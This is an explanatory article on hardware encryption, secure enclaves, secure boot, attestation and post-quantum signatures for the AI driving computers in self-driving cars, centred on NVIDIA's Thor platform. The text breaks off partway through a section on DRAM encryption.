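# Hardware encryption and secure enclaves for AI chips in self-driving cars

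## What a driving computer holds and who might attack it

A self-driving car carries a driving computer, a circuit board that turns data from cameras and other sensors into steering, braking and acceleration commands. Neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers called weights, do much of this work. Hardware encryption scrambles data such as these weights with circuits built into the chip. A secure enclave is an area of processor and memory that the main operating system cannot read or alter. Data centres use both techniques and also keep their machines behind locked doors. But carmakers sell their computers to the public inside cars, and anyone who buys or steals a car can remove the board and attach probes to it for as long as they like.

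### From the lens to the brakes

NVIDIA's DRIVE AGX Thor is a current driving computer that BYD, Li Auto, Volvo Cars and the trucking company Aurora are building on, according to NVIDIA's *Take It for a Spin*. Its main component is a system-on-chip (SoC), a single chip that holds processors, memory controllers, security hardware and a neural accelerator (here a GPU), which runs the networks. For the developer kit, the version it sells to engineers, NVIDIA (2025) lists up to 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, 64 GB of working memory (DRAM) that can move 273 GB a second, 256 GB of flash storage, and 350 watts of power. The kit also has 14 processor cores and sockets for 18 cameras, according to NVIDIA's announcement. The DRAM is on separate chips, and an attacker could reach the wires between them and the SoC with a probe.

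When a pedestrian steps into the road, a camera's image sensor captures a frame and sends it down a cable. At the other end, a chip called the deserializer unpacks the stream, and the SoC receives it over a camera bus and runs it through an image processor. NVIDIA's *Camera Stack* describes this route. The frame then stays in DRAM until the neural network reads it. Texas Instruments (2025) describes another automotive chip, whose camera receiver writes frames directly into memory without involving a processor core.

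NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 is an example of a network that processes the frame. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes its three parts: a vision encoder that turns images into lists of numbers, a language decoder that writes a short chain of reasoning, and an action decoder that produces steering and acceleration. The output is a path of 64 points, a tenth of a second apart, covering the next 6.4 seconds (NVIDIA, *LLM Info*, 2026). Control software converts the start of that path into a braking request and sends it to the brakes' own controller over one of the car's internal networks (the kit has connectors for two common types, CAN and FlexRay). A separate safety microcontroller beside the SoC receives reports of hardware, voltage and temperature faults, according to NVIDIA's (2025) feature list for DriveOS 7.0, Thor's operating system.

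A driving computer has to do all this quickly. The driving network in *AUGUstus* (2026) takes 83 milliseconds per decision on a real vehicle, and at 50 km/h a car covers 1.15 metres in that time. A security check that delays the frame or the weights increases that distance.

The weights take up far more memory than the frame. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) works with Alpamayo 1.5, a model with ten billion weights. The model needs about 31.6 GB of memory to generate six candidate paths, or 18.3 GB once most of the weights are reduced from 16 bits to 4. That is far too much to keep inside the SoC, so the weights stay in DRAM while the car drives and the GPU fetches them over the memory wires. The language part alone has eight billion weights, or 16 GB at 16 bits each, and the unmodified network rereads them for every word fragment in its reasoning. Each reading takes about 59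 milliseconds at Thor's bandwidth, so a complete copy of the language weights would soon pass anyone tapping unencrypted memory wires.

Production cars will carry smaller models. NVIDIA presents the Alpamayo models as teachers that run in data centres, which developers use to train compact student models for Thor. It expects the first production vehicles with such students around the end of 2026 or early 2027. The largest teacher, with 34 billion weights, needed about 72,000 megabytes of memory in NVIDIA's own test, too much to fit in Thor's memory.

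Recordings take up even more space. *DAVOS* (2026), a paper on an operating system for vehicles, describes cars that continuously sense, store and exchange large volumes of data. NVIDIA's public driving dataset contains 1,700 hours of recordings from seven cameras, most of it with laser and radar data, and fills 133 terabytes, or about 78 GB an hour. At that rate the kit's flash storage would be full in a little over three hours, so a car must choose what to keep or carry another drive. A car's recordings also show faces, number plates and the owner's front door.

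The keys take up almost no space and are stored deepest in the chip. According to NVIDIA's *Jetson Thor Boot Flow*, Jetson Thor, the robotics version of the board, stores the keys for checking and decrypting start-up software in the read-only memory of its platform security controller. This controller is a security module, a small isolated processor that holds keys and does cryptography.

| | Car off | Car driving |
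|---|---|---|
| Weights | Flash storage | DRAM, and a piece at a time in the GPU |
| First start-up code | Read-only memory in the SoC | Read-only memory in the SoC |
| Other code | Flash storage | DRAM and processor caches |
| Root keys | Read-only memory and fuses in the SoC | Security module |
| Camera frames | None | Cable, camera bus, image processor, DRAM |
| Recordings | Flash storage or an added drive | DRAM, then storage |

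Everything except the first start-up code and the root keys is held at some point outside the SoC, on parts that anyone who opens the case can reach.

### Four attackers

A remote intruder attacks without touching the car. In *Securing the AI-Enabled Software-defined Vehicle*, Jones, a system architect at Arm (which designs Thor's processor cores), identifies the dashboard and entertainment system as the most exposed part, because it connects to the cloud, phones and downloaded apps. From there, an intruder may find a way to the rest of the vehicle. Jones lists theft, ransom and personal data such as payment details as motives. This attacker is dangerous because a flaw in one car's software is usually present in every car of that model.

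The owner, by contrast, has only one car but unlimited time with it. Jones describes customers who bypass security controls to switch on features they have not paid for, or who fit cheaper unofficial parts. Neither group wants to hurt anybody, but an owner may enable a driving function that the maker never tested with that car's sensors, and an unofficial part may contain software that a stranger controls. NVIDIA's production version of DriveOS disables the console and remote login that engineers use during development. This closes the easiest ways in, but the owner still has physical access to the whole board.

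A competitor who wants a car's AI model can buy the car. Jones counts AI models among the valuable assets in an automated vehicle. Alpamayo's largest model, for example, was trained on roughly 115,000 hours of driving video and more than a billion images, and a competitor who copies a finished network avoids the expense of training one. This attacker has laboratory equipment, skilled staff and enough money to ruin several boards, and wants to read the weights without changing them, so the car drives the same after the copying as before.

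Another attacker wants to cause a crash, either to kill a particular passenger or to frighten the public. This attacker cares about secrets only if they help change what the car does. They may have a few minutes alone with the victim's car, a remote connection to it, or only the chance to place an object beside the road. A copy of the neural network would help them, because they could search it at home for scenes that it misreads. A copy stolen for a competitor may therefore also help someone cause a crash. A stolen key is more dangerous still if the maker has put the same one in every car, since an attacker could extract it from a single board and use it against the whole fleet.

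### What each kind of cryptography protects

These attackers threaten different properties of the data. Secrecy means nobody can read the data without permission. Integrity means nobody has changed it. Freshness means it is current rather than an old valid copy, and availability means the car can use it when needed. People often use "secure" to cover all four, but a design can have some of these properties without the others.

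Symmetric encryption keeps data secret by using one key to both scramble and unscramble it. For example, suppose a weight of eleven is stored as the four bits 1011, and the key is 0110. Encryption flips each bit of the weight where the key has a 1, which gives 1101. Flipping the same bits again restores 1011. A thief who reads 1101 learns nothing about the weight, provided the key is random and used only once. But if an attacker overwrites the first bit, the memory holds 0101, which the car decrypts to 0011, changing the weight from eleven to three. The attacker can break the data's integrity this way without knowing the key or the original value. Real hardware uses stronger ciphers. NVIDIA's *Memory Encryption* describes one called AES-XTS, which Jetson Thor applies to certain regions of DRAM. With AES-XTS, a tampered block decrypts to unpredictable noise, so the attacker cannot choose the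 new value, but the cipher by itself does not detect the tampering.

A car can detect a change to a file by computing the file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, and comparing it with a stored one. Thor's start-up code checks its configuration table with the hash SHA-512, according to NVIDIA's *Boot ROM Core Concept*. SHA-512 produces 512 bits whether the input is a single letter or 20 GB of weights, and altering one weight changes about half of those bits. But anyone can compute a hash, so an attacker who can replace both the weights and the stored fingerprint will pass the check.

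A digital signature closes that gap with a pair of keys. The maker signs the file with a private key that never leaves its premises, and the car checks the signature with a public key. In a toy example of the RSA scheme, the private key is 7, the public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the hash of the weights file is 4. The maker computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33, and ships the remainder, 16, with the file as its signature. The car computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash it computes from the file. An owner who dismantles the car finds only the public key. An attacker could work out the private key from numbers this small in a minute, so real RSA keys are thousands of bits long. The attacker might also try to swap in a different public key, so Thor's production boards compare a hash of the public key with a value burnt into fuses on the chip.

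A signature does not keep a model's weights secret, but not all weights need to be secret. In August 2026 NVIDIA made the weights of its largest Alpamayo model available for commercial use, free for anyone to download. A carmaker that builds on this model does not need to hide the original weights, but its cars still need a signature on whatever version they run, because changing even a few weights produces a network that nobody has tested.

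Signatures are slow for camera frames that arrive thirty times a second. A message authentication code (MAC) is faster. The camera and the computer share a secret key K, and the camera sends a short tag, t = MAC(K, m), with each frame m. The computer recalculates the tag and compares the two. Someone who swaps the frame on the cable cannot produce the matching tag without K. Both ends hold K, however, so a thief who extracts it from the camera can forge frames. Unlike a MAC, the error-correcting code in Thor's DRAM uses no secret key. It repairs one accidentally flipped bit and detects two, but an attacker who can write both false data and its check bits can make them match.

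A MAC alone does not show that a frame is fresh. An attacker could record a frame of an empty road, along with its tag, and replay it when a pedestrian steps out, and the tag would still be valid. The usual remedy is to include a counter n in the calculation, t = MAC(K, n ‖ m), where ‖ means "joined to". The computer then rejects any frame whose counter is not higher than the previous frame's. NVIDIA's list for DriveOS 7.0 includes such checks on camera messages, covering their authenticity, their order, and whether any are missing.

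Software has the same problem on a longer timescale, because an old version with a flaw that has since been fixed still carries a valid signature. DriveOS therefore compares the version of its filesystem with a ratchet value, a number meant only to increase. The storage that holds this number must itself resist replay. According to NVIDIA's *Security Framework*, the main flash storage in DriveOS 7.0 does not support replay protection, so data that needs it must go on a separate flash chip.

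A car can become unavailable even when every security check works correctly. If the flash storage corrupts the signed software, the computer will not load it and the car will not start. DriveOS can keep a recovery copy on a second flash chip for this case, which helps when the car is parked. But if the computer rejects camera frames while the car is travelling at 100 km/h, there is no time to restart.

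### The safety argument

Carmakers have commercial reasons for all this, since it protects paid features and trade secrets and guards against ransom demands. The claim that it also makes driving safer needs a separate argument, given below.

1. A car drives as tested only if its code, weights and inputs are as tested.
2. Attackers can change these, or use a stolen copy of the network to find its weaknesses.
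3. Hardware cryptography prevents this or reveals it.
4. The delays and failures of the cryptography do less harm than it prevents.

Therefore such protection makes driving safer.

Suriyanarayanan and Iacob (2026) argue for much of the third premise in *Securing the AI-Driven Vehicle*. They propose protecting the whole path from the sensors through the AI processors to the units that control the actuators. All of this protection rests on a hardware root of trust, the unchangeable code and keys on which every later check depends. They also address the delay in the fourth premise and say their design avoids unacceptable variation in timing.

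The first premise states only a necessary condition. A car with every bit intact can still misjudge a scene that nobody thought to test, so cryptography can at best preserve the safety that a network already has. The word "inputs" in the premise is awkward because no street looks the same twice. A frame can be "as tested" only in the sense that a genuine, working sensor just captured it.

The second premise combines two claims that need separate evidence. Changing the weights is an attack on integrity and can directly cause a crash. Stealing them is an attack on secrecy, and somebody would still have to find a weakness in the copy and exploit it on the road. NVIDIA says that its open models support "safer, more transparent" deployment. If that is right, keeping the weights secret may not improve safety and may even reduce it, but protecting their integrity matters just as much.

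The fourth compares the crashes that protection prevents with the crashes it causes. Let a be the number of crashes that attacks would cause per billion kilometres in unprotected cars, r the share of those crashes that protection stops, and c the number per billion kilometres that protection itself causes, through a late frame or a false alarm. Protection makes driving safer only if r × a is greater than c. But a depends on how many people will attack and how hard they will try, while every protected car runs the risk in c on every trip, even if nobody attacks.

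## Security modules, secure enclaves and secure boot

Hardware cryptography can prevent or reveal tampering only if some part of the car is beyond the attacker's reach. A program that checks signatures is useless if an attacker can replace it, and a key is no longer secret if the main operating system can read it. Chip designers isolate these parts with security modules, a processor feature called TrustZone, and confidential computing. The industry loosely calls all of them "secure enclaves", although they protect against different people and hold very different amounts of data.

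### Security modules

A security module has its own small processor, memory and cryptographic circuits. When the main processor sends it a request, such as a message that needs an authentication tag, the module returns the tag but never the key used to compute it. An intruder who controls the operating system can therefore misuse a key for as long as the intrusion lasts, but cannot copy it and use it elsewhere. Engineers usually call the module an HSM, though NVIDIA's DriveOS list also uses HSM for a unit that reports hardware faults.

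Audi and BMW helped develop one of the first common designs, the Secure Hardware Extension (SHE), around 2009. SHE adds an encryption circuit and a few slots for 128-bit keys to a car's microcontroller. It cannot check public-key signatures, so it checks start-up code with a message authentication code (MAC), and anyone who extracts the MAC's key from a controller can approve their own code for that controller. EVITA, a research project that the European Union funded from 2008 to 2011, described modules in three sizes, the smallest for sensors and the largest with public-key circuits for messages between cars. According to a 2024 account by Rambus, which sells designs for security modules, the modules began as separate chips or parts of microcontrollers and later moved into the system-on-chip (SoC), sometimes several to a chip. This move also put the wires between the module and the processor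 inside the silicon, where they are much harder to probe. Rambus's current product still supports an extended version of the SHE interface.

According to NVIDIA, Jetson Thor has three security modules. The platform security controller handles start-up. Another module follows SAE J3101, an industry standard for protected hardware in road vehicles, and manages camera security and the keys for messages between the car's controllers. StrongBox holds the keys for Android Automotive, an operating system for dashboards. Keeping these keys separate from the cameras' keys makes sense because the dashboard is the part most exposed to remote intruders. The chipmaker NXP says on its product page that its rival design, the *Hardware Security Engine (HSE)*, protects keys "even if software is compromised". NXP also advertises protection against fault injection (disturbing a chip so that it makes an error)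 and side channels (leakage such as electromagnetic emission), and cites certificates from outside laboratories.

A driving network does not fit inside a security module. The language part of Alpamayo 1.5 takes 16 GB, while a module typically has a few hundred kilobytes to a few megabytes of memory and no circuits for running a network. The module can protect the key that decrypts the weights, but the decrypted weights have to go to the GPU.

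### TrustZone

TrustZone, a feature of Arm's processor cores, lets the same cores switch between a normal world, which runs the main operating system, and a secure world, which runs a much smaller trusted one. The hardware stops the normal world from reading the secure world's memory. NVIDIA's *Understanding Security* describes how this works on Xavier, an older driving chip. A program in the normal world makes a special call, monitor firmware switches the core to the secure world, and a trusted application handles the request and returns the result.

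To save a password, the trusted application can encrypt it, add a MAC, and pass the result to an ordinary program in the normal world, which writes the file to disk. This protects the password's secrecy and integrity, because an intruder who controls the main operating system cannot read the password or change it unnoticed. The intruder can still make the password unavailable by deleting the file or by no longer calling the trusted application, since every exchange starts from the normal world.

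The two worlds also share processor caches, so a program can sometimes infer what another has been doing by timing its own memory reads. NVIDIA therefore advises developers not to keep sensitive keys unencrypted in a trusted application's normal memory, and offers small uncached buffers for them. TrustZone by itself also does not stop someone from reading data with a probe on the memory wires. According to NVIDIA, Jetson Thor encrypts the secure world's region of DRAM for that reason.

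The secure region is part of the ordinary DRAM, so a designer could in principle make it big enough for a driving network. But the GPU's driver and scheduling software usually run in the normal world. Moving them into the secure world would enlarge the trusted operating system, which engineers keep small because any flaw in it could expose every key it handles. Running the network on the processor cores instead would be far too slow for driving.

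### Confidential computing

Cloud companies offer confidential computing to customers who do not want to trust them. It protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares its hardware with others. The hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, still allocates memory and processor time to each one, but the hardware encrypts the memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot access. Some data-centre GPUs extend this protection to the work they do for the virtual machine. The protected area can include most of the GPU's memory, so a large neural network fits easily.

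This would suit a car, since DriveOS also runs its driving software in virtual machines under a hypervisor. Thor's GPU belongs to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, whose data-centre versions support confidential computing. A developer asked on NVIDIA's forum how to switch it on for Jetson Thor (*Enabling NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) and TDISP on Jetson AGX Thor*). The reply was that it seems not to work there and is only for discrete GPUs, which are on a separate chip. The developer also asked about TDISP, which secures the connection between a confidential virtual machine and a separate device such as a plug-in GPU. Thor's GPU shares a chip and DRAM with the processor cores, which may be part of the reason NVIDIA's existing method does not carry over.

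Another forum thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, gives the same answer for a desktop computer whose Blackwell GPU is also integrated with Arm cores. A tentative reply about a robotics board is weak evidence about the automotive version, but NVIDIA's feature list for DriveOS 7.0 also omits confidential computing, so a carmaker should assume that Thor does not have it.

| | What it isolates | Whom it keeps out | Does a large driving network fit? |
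|---|---|---|---|
| Security module | Keys and the operations that use them | All software on the main processor, and some physical attackers | No |
| TrustZone | A small operating system and its applications | The main operating system | Not in practice, because the GPU is outside |
| Confidential computing | A whole virtual machine, and its GPU work on some data-centre GPUs | The hypervisor and whoever runs the machine | Yes, but apparently not on Thor |

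On Thor, the network runs outside any enclave, in memory that the main operating system controls, so the car depends on having started the right operating system to run the right weights.

### Secure boot

When a driver switches on a car with Thor, two small processors start before the cores that will run the driving software have power, according to NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Boot Flow*. One handles start-up and power management, and the other is the platform security controller. Both run code from read-only memory, which nobody can change after the chip leaves the factory. This code and the chip's fuses form the root of trust.

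1. The read-only code loads a configuration table and the carmaker's public keys from flash storage, and checks the keys against the fuses.
2. It loads the first changeable program, called Microboot 1, and checks two signatures on it, one from NVIDIA and one from the carmaker. A thief with only the carmaker's private key cannot replace this program.
3. Microboot 1 sets the clocks and gets the DRAM and the processor cores ready. It also loads and checks the firmware (built-in software) for the GPU and the security modules, according to NVIDIA's *Microboot 1 and PSC-BL1*.
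4. Later loaders bring in the trusted operating system and the hypervisor. One signed header can list the hashes of up to eight files, so the chip checks one signature for all eight.
5. A small loader inside the hypervisor starts each virtual machine and checks its operating system.

NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, a guide for the Jetson boards, explains how the first step works with up to 16 public keys, although the fuses have room for only one hash. The carmaker hashes each key, joins the results together and hashes them again:

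F = SHA-512(h₀ ‖ h₁ ‖ … ‖ h₁₅), where hᵢ = SHA-512(public key i)

The carmaker burns the 64 bytes of F into the fuses. Later the chip can read the list of key hashes from ordinary flash storage, recompute F from it, and compare the result with the value in the fuses. If an attacker puts a different key on the list, the two values don't match and the chip rejects the list.

If every boot stage checks the next before running it, only code that the carmaker or NVIDIA signed will start. But one skipped check exposes every later stage. Researchers defeated the boot chain of Tesla's driving computer by disturbing the chip, without forging a signature.

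Secure boot may also leave the driving network's weights unchecked. NVIDIA's *Authentication and Validation of Binaries* lists what the loaders check, from the first firmware to the virtual machine's operating system and its calibration data. The list does not include driving networks, which are stored as large files and are protected only if the carmaker puts them in a filesystem that DriveOS checks or writes its own check into the driving software. Xavier's default layout has a read-only partition for the operating system and a writable one for applications and other files. The writable partition is convenient for weights that change every few weeks, but an intruder could alter them there and the car could still pass every start-up check.

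The carmaker has to turn on secure boot in the factory by burning fuses, and on Xavier it cannot do this later by remote update. The private key can stay at headquarters, so the factory itself need not be secure. The Jetson software also comes with default keys for signing updates and trusted applications. NVIDIA's *Security Keys List* warns that manufacturers must replace these keys before selling a product. Anyone can download the defaults and use them to sign software that will be accepted by any product that still uses them.

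### Old software with valid signatures

To reject old versions with known flaws, whose signatures are still valid, the chip stores a minimum version number in fuses, as NVIDIA's *Bootloader Ratcheting* explains. NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* gives the rule. Let s be the version number in the software and h the number in the fuses:

- If s < h, the computer refuses to load the software.
- If s = h, it loads it.
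- If s > h, it loads it and burns more fuses until h equals s.

Software can change a fuse from 0 to 1 but not back to 0, so nobody can lower h, not even an owner with physical access to the board.

Thor sets the minimum version for programs that NVIDIA writes by adding two fuse counters, one belonging to NVIDIA and one to the carmaker. If NVIDIA's counter is at 3 and the carmaker's is at 2, the minimum is version 5. This lets a carmaker retire a faulty NVIDIA program in cars it has already sold.

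Rollback protection is optional, so a car may not use it even if its chip supports it. A separate fuse controls whether the counter can rise after the car leaves the factory. If the carmaker has not burnt this fuse, the loader skips the counter update. Only software enforces this check, according to NVIDIA's *Opt-in Fuse*. The guide for the later DriveOS 7.2.5 still includes the opt-in fuse (*NVIDIA's Version Control and Anti-Rollback*).

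Carmakers have a legitimate reason to hesitate to raise the counter. If a new network turns out to brake hard for shadows on the road and the counter has already risen, the carmaker cannot simply reinstall the old network. It has to sign the old weights again under a higher version number and send them out, and its cars keep braking for shadows until the update is installed. The carmaker could instead wait a few weeks before raising the counter, until it knows that the new version drives well, but during that time an attacker can still install the old version with its known flaw.

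### Sending new weights to a car

DriveOS 7.0 can authenticate the packages its update service delivers. Such systems vary in their details, but an update with, say, 4 GB of new weights would typically go as follows.

The carmaker first tests the new weights with one version of the driving code on one model of car. It computes the hash of the weights and writes a manifest, a short file that lists this hash, the version number, the car model and the code that the weights belong with. It then signs the manifest on a computer without an internet connection. The signature covers only the manifest, and with the 3,072-bit RSA keys that Jetson Thor accepts, it takes up 384 bytes however large the weights are.

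The car downloads the package into an unused section of its storage while it keeps driving with the old weights. It checks the signature on the manifest, confirms that the update is for this model and has a higher version number than the installed version, and compares the hash of the downloaded weights with the hash in the manifest. Once the car is parked, it restarts from the new copy. It keeps the old copy as a backup, and it increases the counter only after the new copy has started properly.

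The manifest matters as much as the signature. If the carmaker signed the weights and the code separately, an attacker could combine last year's weights with this year's code. Both would be genuine, but nobody would have tested them together. An attacker could also load weights from a sister model whose cameras sit ten centimetres higher.

An attacker who cannot forge an update may still block it, for example by jamming the car's connection. The fuse counter does not prevent this, because the car receives no information that a newer version exists. Carmakers can reduce this risk with a signed notice of the latest version that expires after a few days, so that a car without a current notice can at least detect a problem.

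A thief may also steal the carmaker's private key. According to NVIDIA's *PKC Key Revocation*, a manufacturer can revoke 15 of Jetson Thor's 16 keys after the sale, but never the last. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide to Enable Secure Boot for Jetson Thor* recommends creating all 16 at the start, because the manufacturer can burn their hash only once. The manufacturer revokes a key through an update that takes two rounds, and the stolen key still works until the second is complete. The board keeps a spare copy of its start-up software, and the chip will not revoke a key that the spare still needs, because the spare would then fail to start.

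A valid signature shows who approved a network's weights but doesn't show how well the network drives the car. If an intruder alters the network on the carmaker's servers before it is signed, every car of that model will accept the signature and install the altered version. Updates make driving safer by fixing known flaws quickly, but they also mean that someone who compromises the carmaker's signing process could attack the whole fleet.

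### Attestation

Secure boot keeps unauthorized software from running on a car, but it doesn't let anyone else check what the car is running. Attestation makes that check possible with a report signed by the car's hardware. A robotaxi company could refuse to dispatch a car whose report fails verification, and a carmaker could withhold the decryption key for its newest model weights until a report shows that the car's software is intact.

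The usual method comes from the trusted platform module (TPM), a type of security chip common in office computers. NVIDIA provides a version in firmware for Jetson Orin, Thor's predecessor, and its list of keys includes TPM keys for Thor as well. NXP's module also offers remote attestation. At power-on a register r contains zero. Before each program runs, the program before it computes the new program's hash and mixes it in:

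r ← SHA-256(r ‖ hash of the next program)

The final value of r depends on every program and on their order. No later program can set r back to a chosen value, since it would have to find inputs that hash to that value. A server then sends the car a random number, and the car signs it together with r using a private key that never leaves the protected hardware. The random number guarantees that the report is new, because an older report would contain a different number. The server compares r with the value it expects for that model and version.

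A valid report lists only what the computer loaded at start-up, so r stays the same if an intruder breaks into the running system later. If no program hashed the weights, the report does not show whether they were altered. The expected value of r identifies only known software, which may well contain undiscovered flaws.

An owner could also keep an unaltered board at home, run altered software on another board in the car, and forward the server's attestation requests to the board at home. The server would then receive a genuine signature from the wrong computer. To catch this, the server would also need proof that the computer answering its requests is connected to the car's cameras and brakes. Even then, attestation would not show what the cameras are seeing.

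The attestation report can also fail to arrive, because a car in a tunnel may be unable to reach the server. If the operator required a fresh report every minute, cars would stop in tunnels. Attestation is therefore better suited to deciding whether a car may start a trip than whether it may continue one.

### Signatures that must last fifteen years

Many cars stay on the road for fifteen years or more, so one sold in December 2026 may still be in use in 2041. Its read-only start-up code will still check signatures with the algorithms it had when the car was sold. Most of today's signatures rely on RSA or elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer could break both.

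The toy RSA key in the previous section shows why. Its public key contained the numbers 33 and 3. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 × 11 can compute (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and then find the private key, 7, which leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by the 3 in the public key and divided by 20. Ordinary computers cannot split the 3,072-bit numbers in real keys, but a sufficiently large quantum computer could do so with an algorithm that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994. An attacker could then read the public key from one car's flash storage, work out the private key, and sign software for every car that accepts it.

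DriveOS 7.0 can check all its start-up software, including its virtual machines' operating systems, with XMSS, a signature scheme that uses only hashes. Suppose the carmaker wants to sign a single digit from 0 to 15. It picks a secret random number, hashes it 15 times in a row and publishes the result. To sign the digit 4, it reveals the value after 4 hashes. The car hashes this value 11 more times and checks that the result matches the published one. A forger could hash the revealed value once more and present it as a signature for 5. To prevent this, the carmaker uses a second chain to sign a check digit, 15 − 4 = 11. The check digit for 5 is 10, so the forger would have to reverse a hash in the second chain. XMSS signatures typically use 67 such chains to cover a 256-bit hash. The best known quantum attack needs about 2¹²⁸ steps to reverse a hash of this length.

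Each set of chains is safe for only one signature, because a forger could combine the values revealed by two. XMSS therefore joins many sets in a tree of hashes, and the hash at the top is the public key. A tree with ten levels has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets, enough to sign something once a week for nearly twenty years. The carmaker must never use a set twice, but could easily do so after restoring the signing computer from an old backup. This makes XMSS awkward for everyday messages, but it works well for software releases, which are rare and come from one place.

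NVIDIA's documents for the Jetson version of Thor are inconsistent about XMSS. The secure boot guide states that Jetson Thor does not currently support it, and the list of keys gives it only for Orin, but the quick start guide includes four XMSS keys in its example for Thor. That arrangement would be sensible if it works, because the XMSS keys take the last four of the 16 places, so the one key that the manufacturer can never revoke is one that a quantum computer should not break. The manufacturer could begin with RSA and move to XMSS later, but it would have to revoke the older keys in time, because the chip accepts any key that is still valid.

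The same guide uses 2,048-bit RSA keys for the next step, in which the start-up software checks the operating system's loader. An attacker with a quantum computer could forge that RSA signature without breaking the XMSS signatures. Jetson Thor's attestation keys also use RSA and elliptic curves, so the same attacker could forge attestation reports. NXP lists quantum-resistant start-up, updates and communications for HSE2, the newer version of its security module.

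Governments have begun to hurry the transition to post-quantum cryptography. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, by Moody, Perlner and colleagues at NIST, the US standards agency (2026), sets out which existing standards a quantum computer would break and what should replace them. On 2 December 2026 three US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The officials saw no immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency urged a faster switch for the government's most sensitive networks. Those networks do not include private cars, but carmakers mostly use the same RSA and elliptic-curve signatures as everyone else.

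Two days earlier, on 30 November, the AI company Anthropic published a quantum attack on certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Two of NIST's new replacement standards depend on the difficulty of related problems. ML-DSA is a signature scheme, and ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key. The attack does not affect XMSS, which does not use lattices, or RSA and elliptic curves, which Shor's algorithm already breaks.

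The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack needs vastly more computation against ML-DSA and ML-KEM than older attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. Cryptographers are worried about how the computation grows with the size of the lattice. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the old attack takes 2^(n/4) steps for a lattice of size n, and the new one takes n^(10 log₂ n). At n = 1,024, the old attack needs 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Doubling n raises the old figure to 2⁵¹² but the new one only to 2¹²¹⁰. Larger keys therefore add much less security than cryptographers had thought, and a modest improvement in the attack could matter a great deal.

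CIRG expects such improvements soon. It still recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because far smaller quantum computers would break the older systems. On 3 December, NIST (2026) issued its own statement on how recent research affects cryptographic security.

The lattice attack gives carmakers a reason to prefer XMSS for start-up software. ML-DSA remains a candidate for attestation, where each car signs reports repeatedly and could not easily keep track of one-time keys. CIRG advises choosing the highest security level that each application can support, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and building systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly. A carmaker can replace a scheme in most of the car's software with an update, but the start-up code in read-only memory will keep the same algorithms for the life of the car.

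## Encrypting weights in storage and in memory

A signature lets a car detect altered weights, but anyone who can read the file can still copy it. Encryption can keep the weights secret for most of their time in the car. Software can encrypt every byte in flash storage. While the car drives, the weights stay in DRAM, and the system-on-chip (SoC) can encrypt each piece as it writes it to memory and decrypt it as it reads it back. But the GPU needs the unencrypted weight when it multiplies that weight by a number from a camera frame.

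### In flash storage

A competitor who buys a car can remove the flash chip and read it with another computer. If the carmaker has encrypted the weights, the competitor also needs the key, which has to be somewhere in the car because the car must load its driving network without asking for a password. On Jetson boards, a trusted application in TrustZone's secure world generates the passphrase during start-up, according to NVIDIA's *Disk Encryption*. The secrecy of the weights therefore depends on secure boot, because altered start-up software could request the passphrase and decrypt the weights.

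The carmaker has to switch this encryption on. A Jetson board encrypts its storage only if the manufacturer chooses that option when installing the software. DriveOS does not encrypt user data by default, according to NVIDIA's *Steps to Enable Data Encryption*. NVIDIA's *Linux Security Hardening* provides a sample set-up for reference only. A carmaker can also develop its own encryption for the weights, as Tesla has.

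Giving each car a different key does only a limited amount to keep the weights secret. Every car of a model carries the same weights, so a competitor who breaks into one car has the network. Separate keys are more useful against tampering, because an attacker cannot use one car's key to produce data that another car will accept.

This kind of disk encryption does not detect changes, so DriveOS has a separate tool, dm-verity, that does. It divides a read-only filesystem into blocks and hashes each one. Then it hashes groups of those hashes, and groups of the results, until a single root hash remains, forming a hash tree, or Merkle tree. With typical 4,096-byte blocks and 32-byte hashes, each block of the tree holds 128 hashes, so four levels are enough for 16 GB of weights.

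When the driving software reads a block of weights, the operating system hashes that block and follows the tree up to the root, without having to read the other 16 GB first. If someone has altered the block, the hashes don't match and the read fails. As NVIDIA points out, the root hash has to be part of the secure boot chain. Otherwise, an attacker could alter the weights, build a new tree over them and replace the root hash. The tool cannot protect weights on a writable partition.

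### Inside the chip

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, writes that encryption protects data in storage and in transit but does nothing for data in use. Techniques such as homomorphic encryption allow computation on encrypted numbers, but Schneier calls them expensive and esoteric, and they are too slow for a car that has to make a decision in a tenth of a second. The GPU therefore computes on unencrypted weights, which are protected by the silicon around them and by rules about which software may read them.

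The circuits that encrypt DRAM are usually in the memory controller, at the edge of the chip. In servers with AMD's confidential computing, according to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), data is unencrypted in the processor's registers and caches but encrypted when it leaves the package for the DRAM. This defends against a probe on the memory wires and against cold-boot extraction, in which an attacker cuts the power and reads the DRAM before its contents fade.

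Memory encryption does not stop software running on the chip from reading the weights. The memory controller decrypts them when a program reads them, whether the program belongs to the carmaker or to an intruder. AMD's servers limit the damage by using a different key for each virtual machine. NVIDIA describes its encryption as transparent to software and relies on access rules in the memory controller to separate the protected regions. A remote intruder who takes over the main operating system can therefore copy the driving network even though the DRAM is encrypted.

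### Two ways to encrypt DRAM

Chip designers mostly choose between AES-XTS and counter mode. Both use the AES cipher, which scrambles 128 bits at a time with a secret key, and both make the result depend on the memory address.

AES-XTS computes a mask T from the address with a second key, and mixes it in before and after the cipher:

C = AES_K(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

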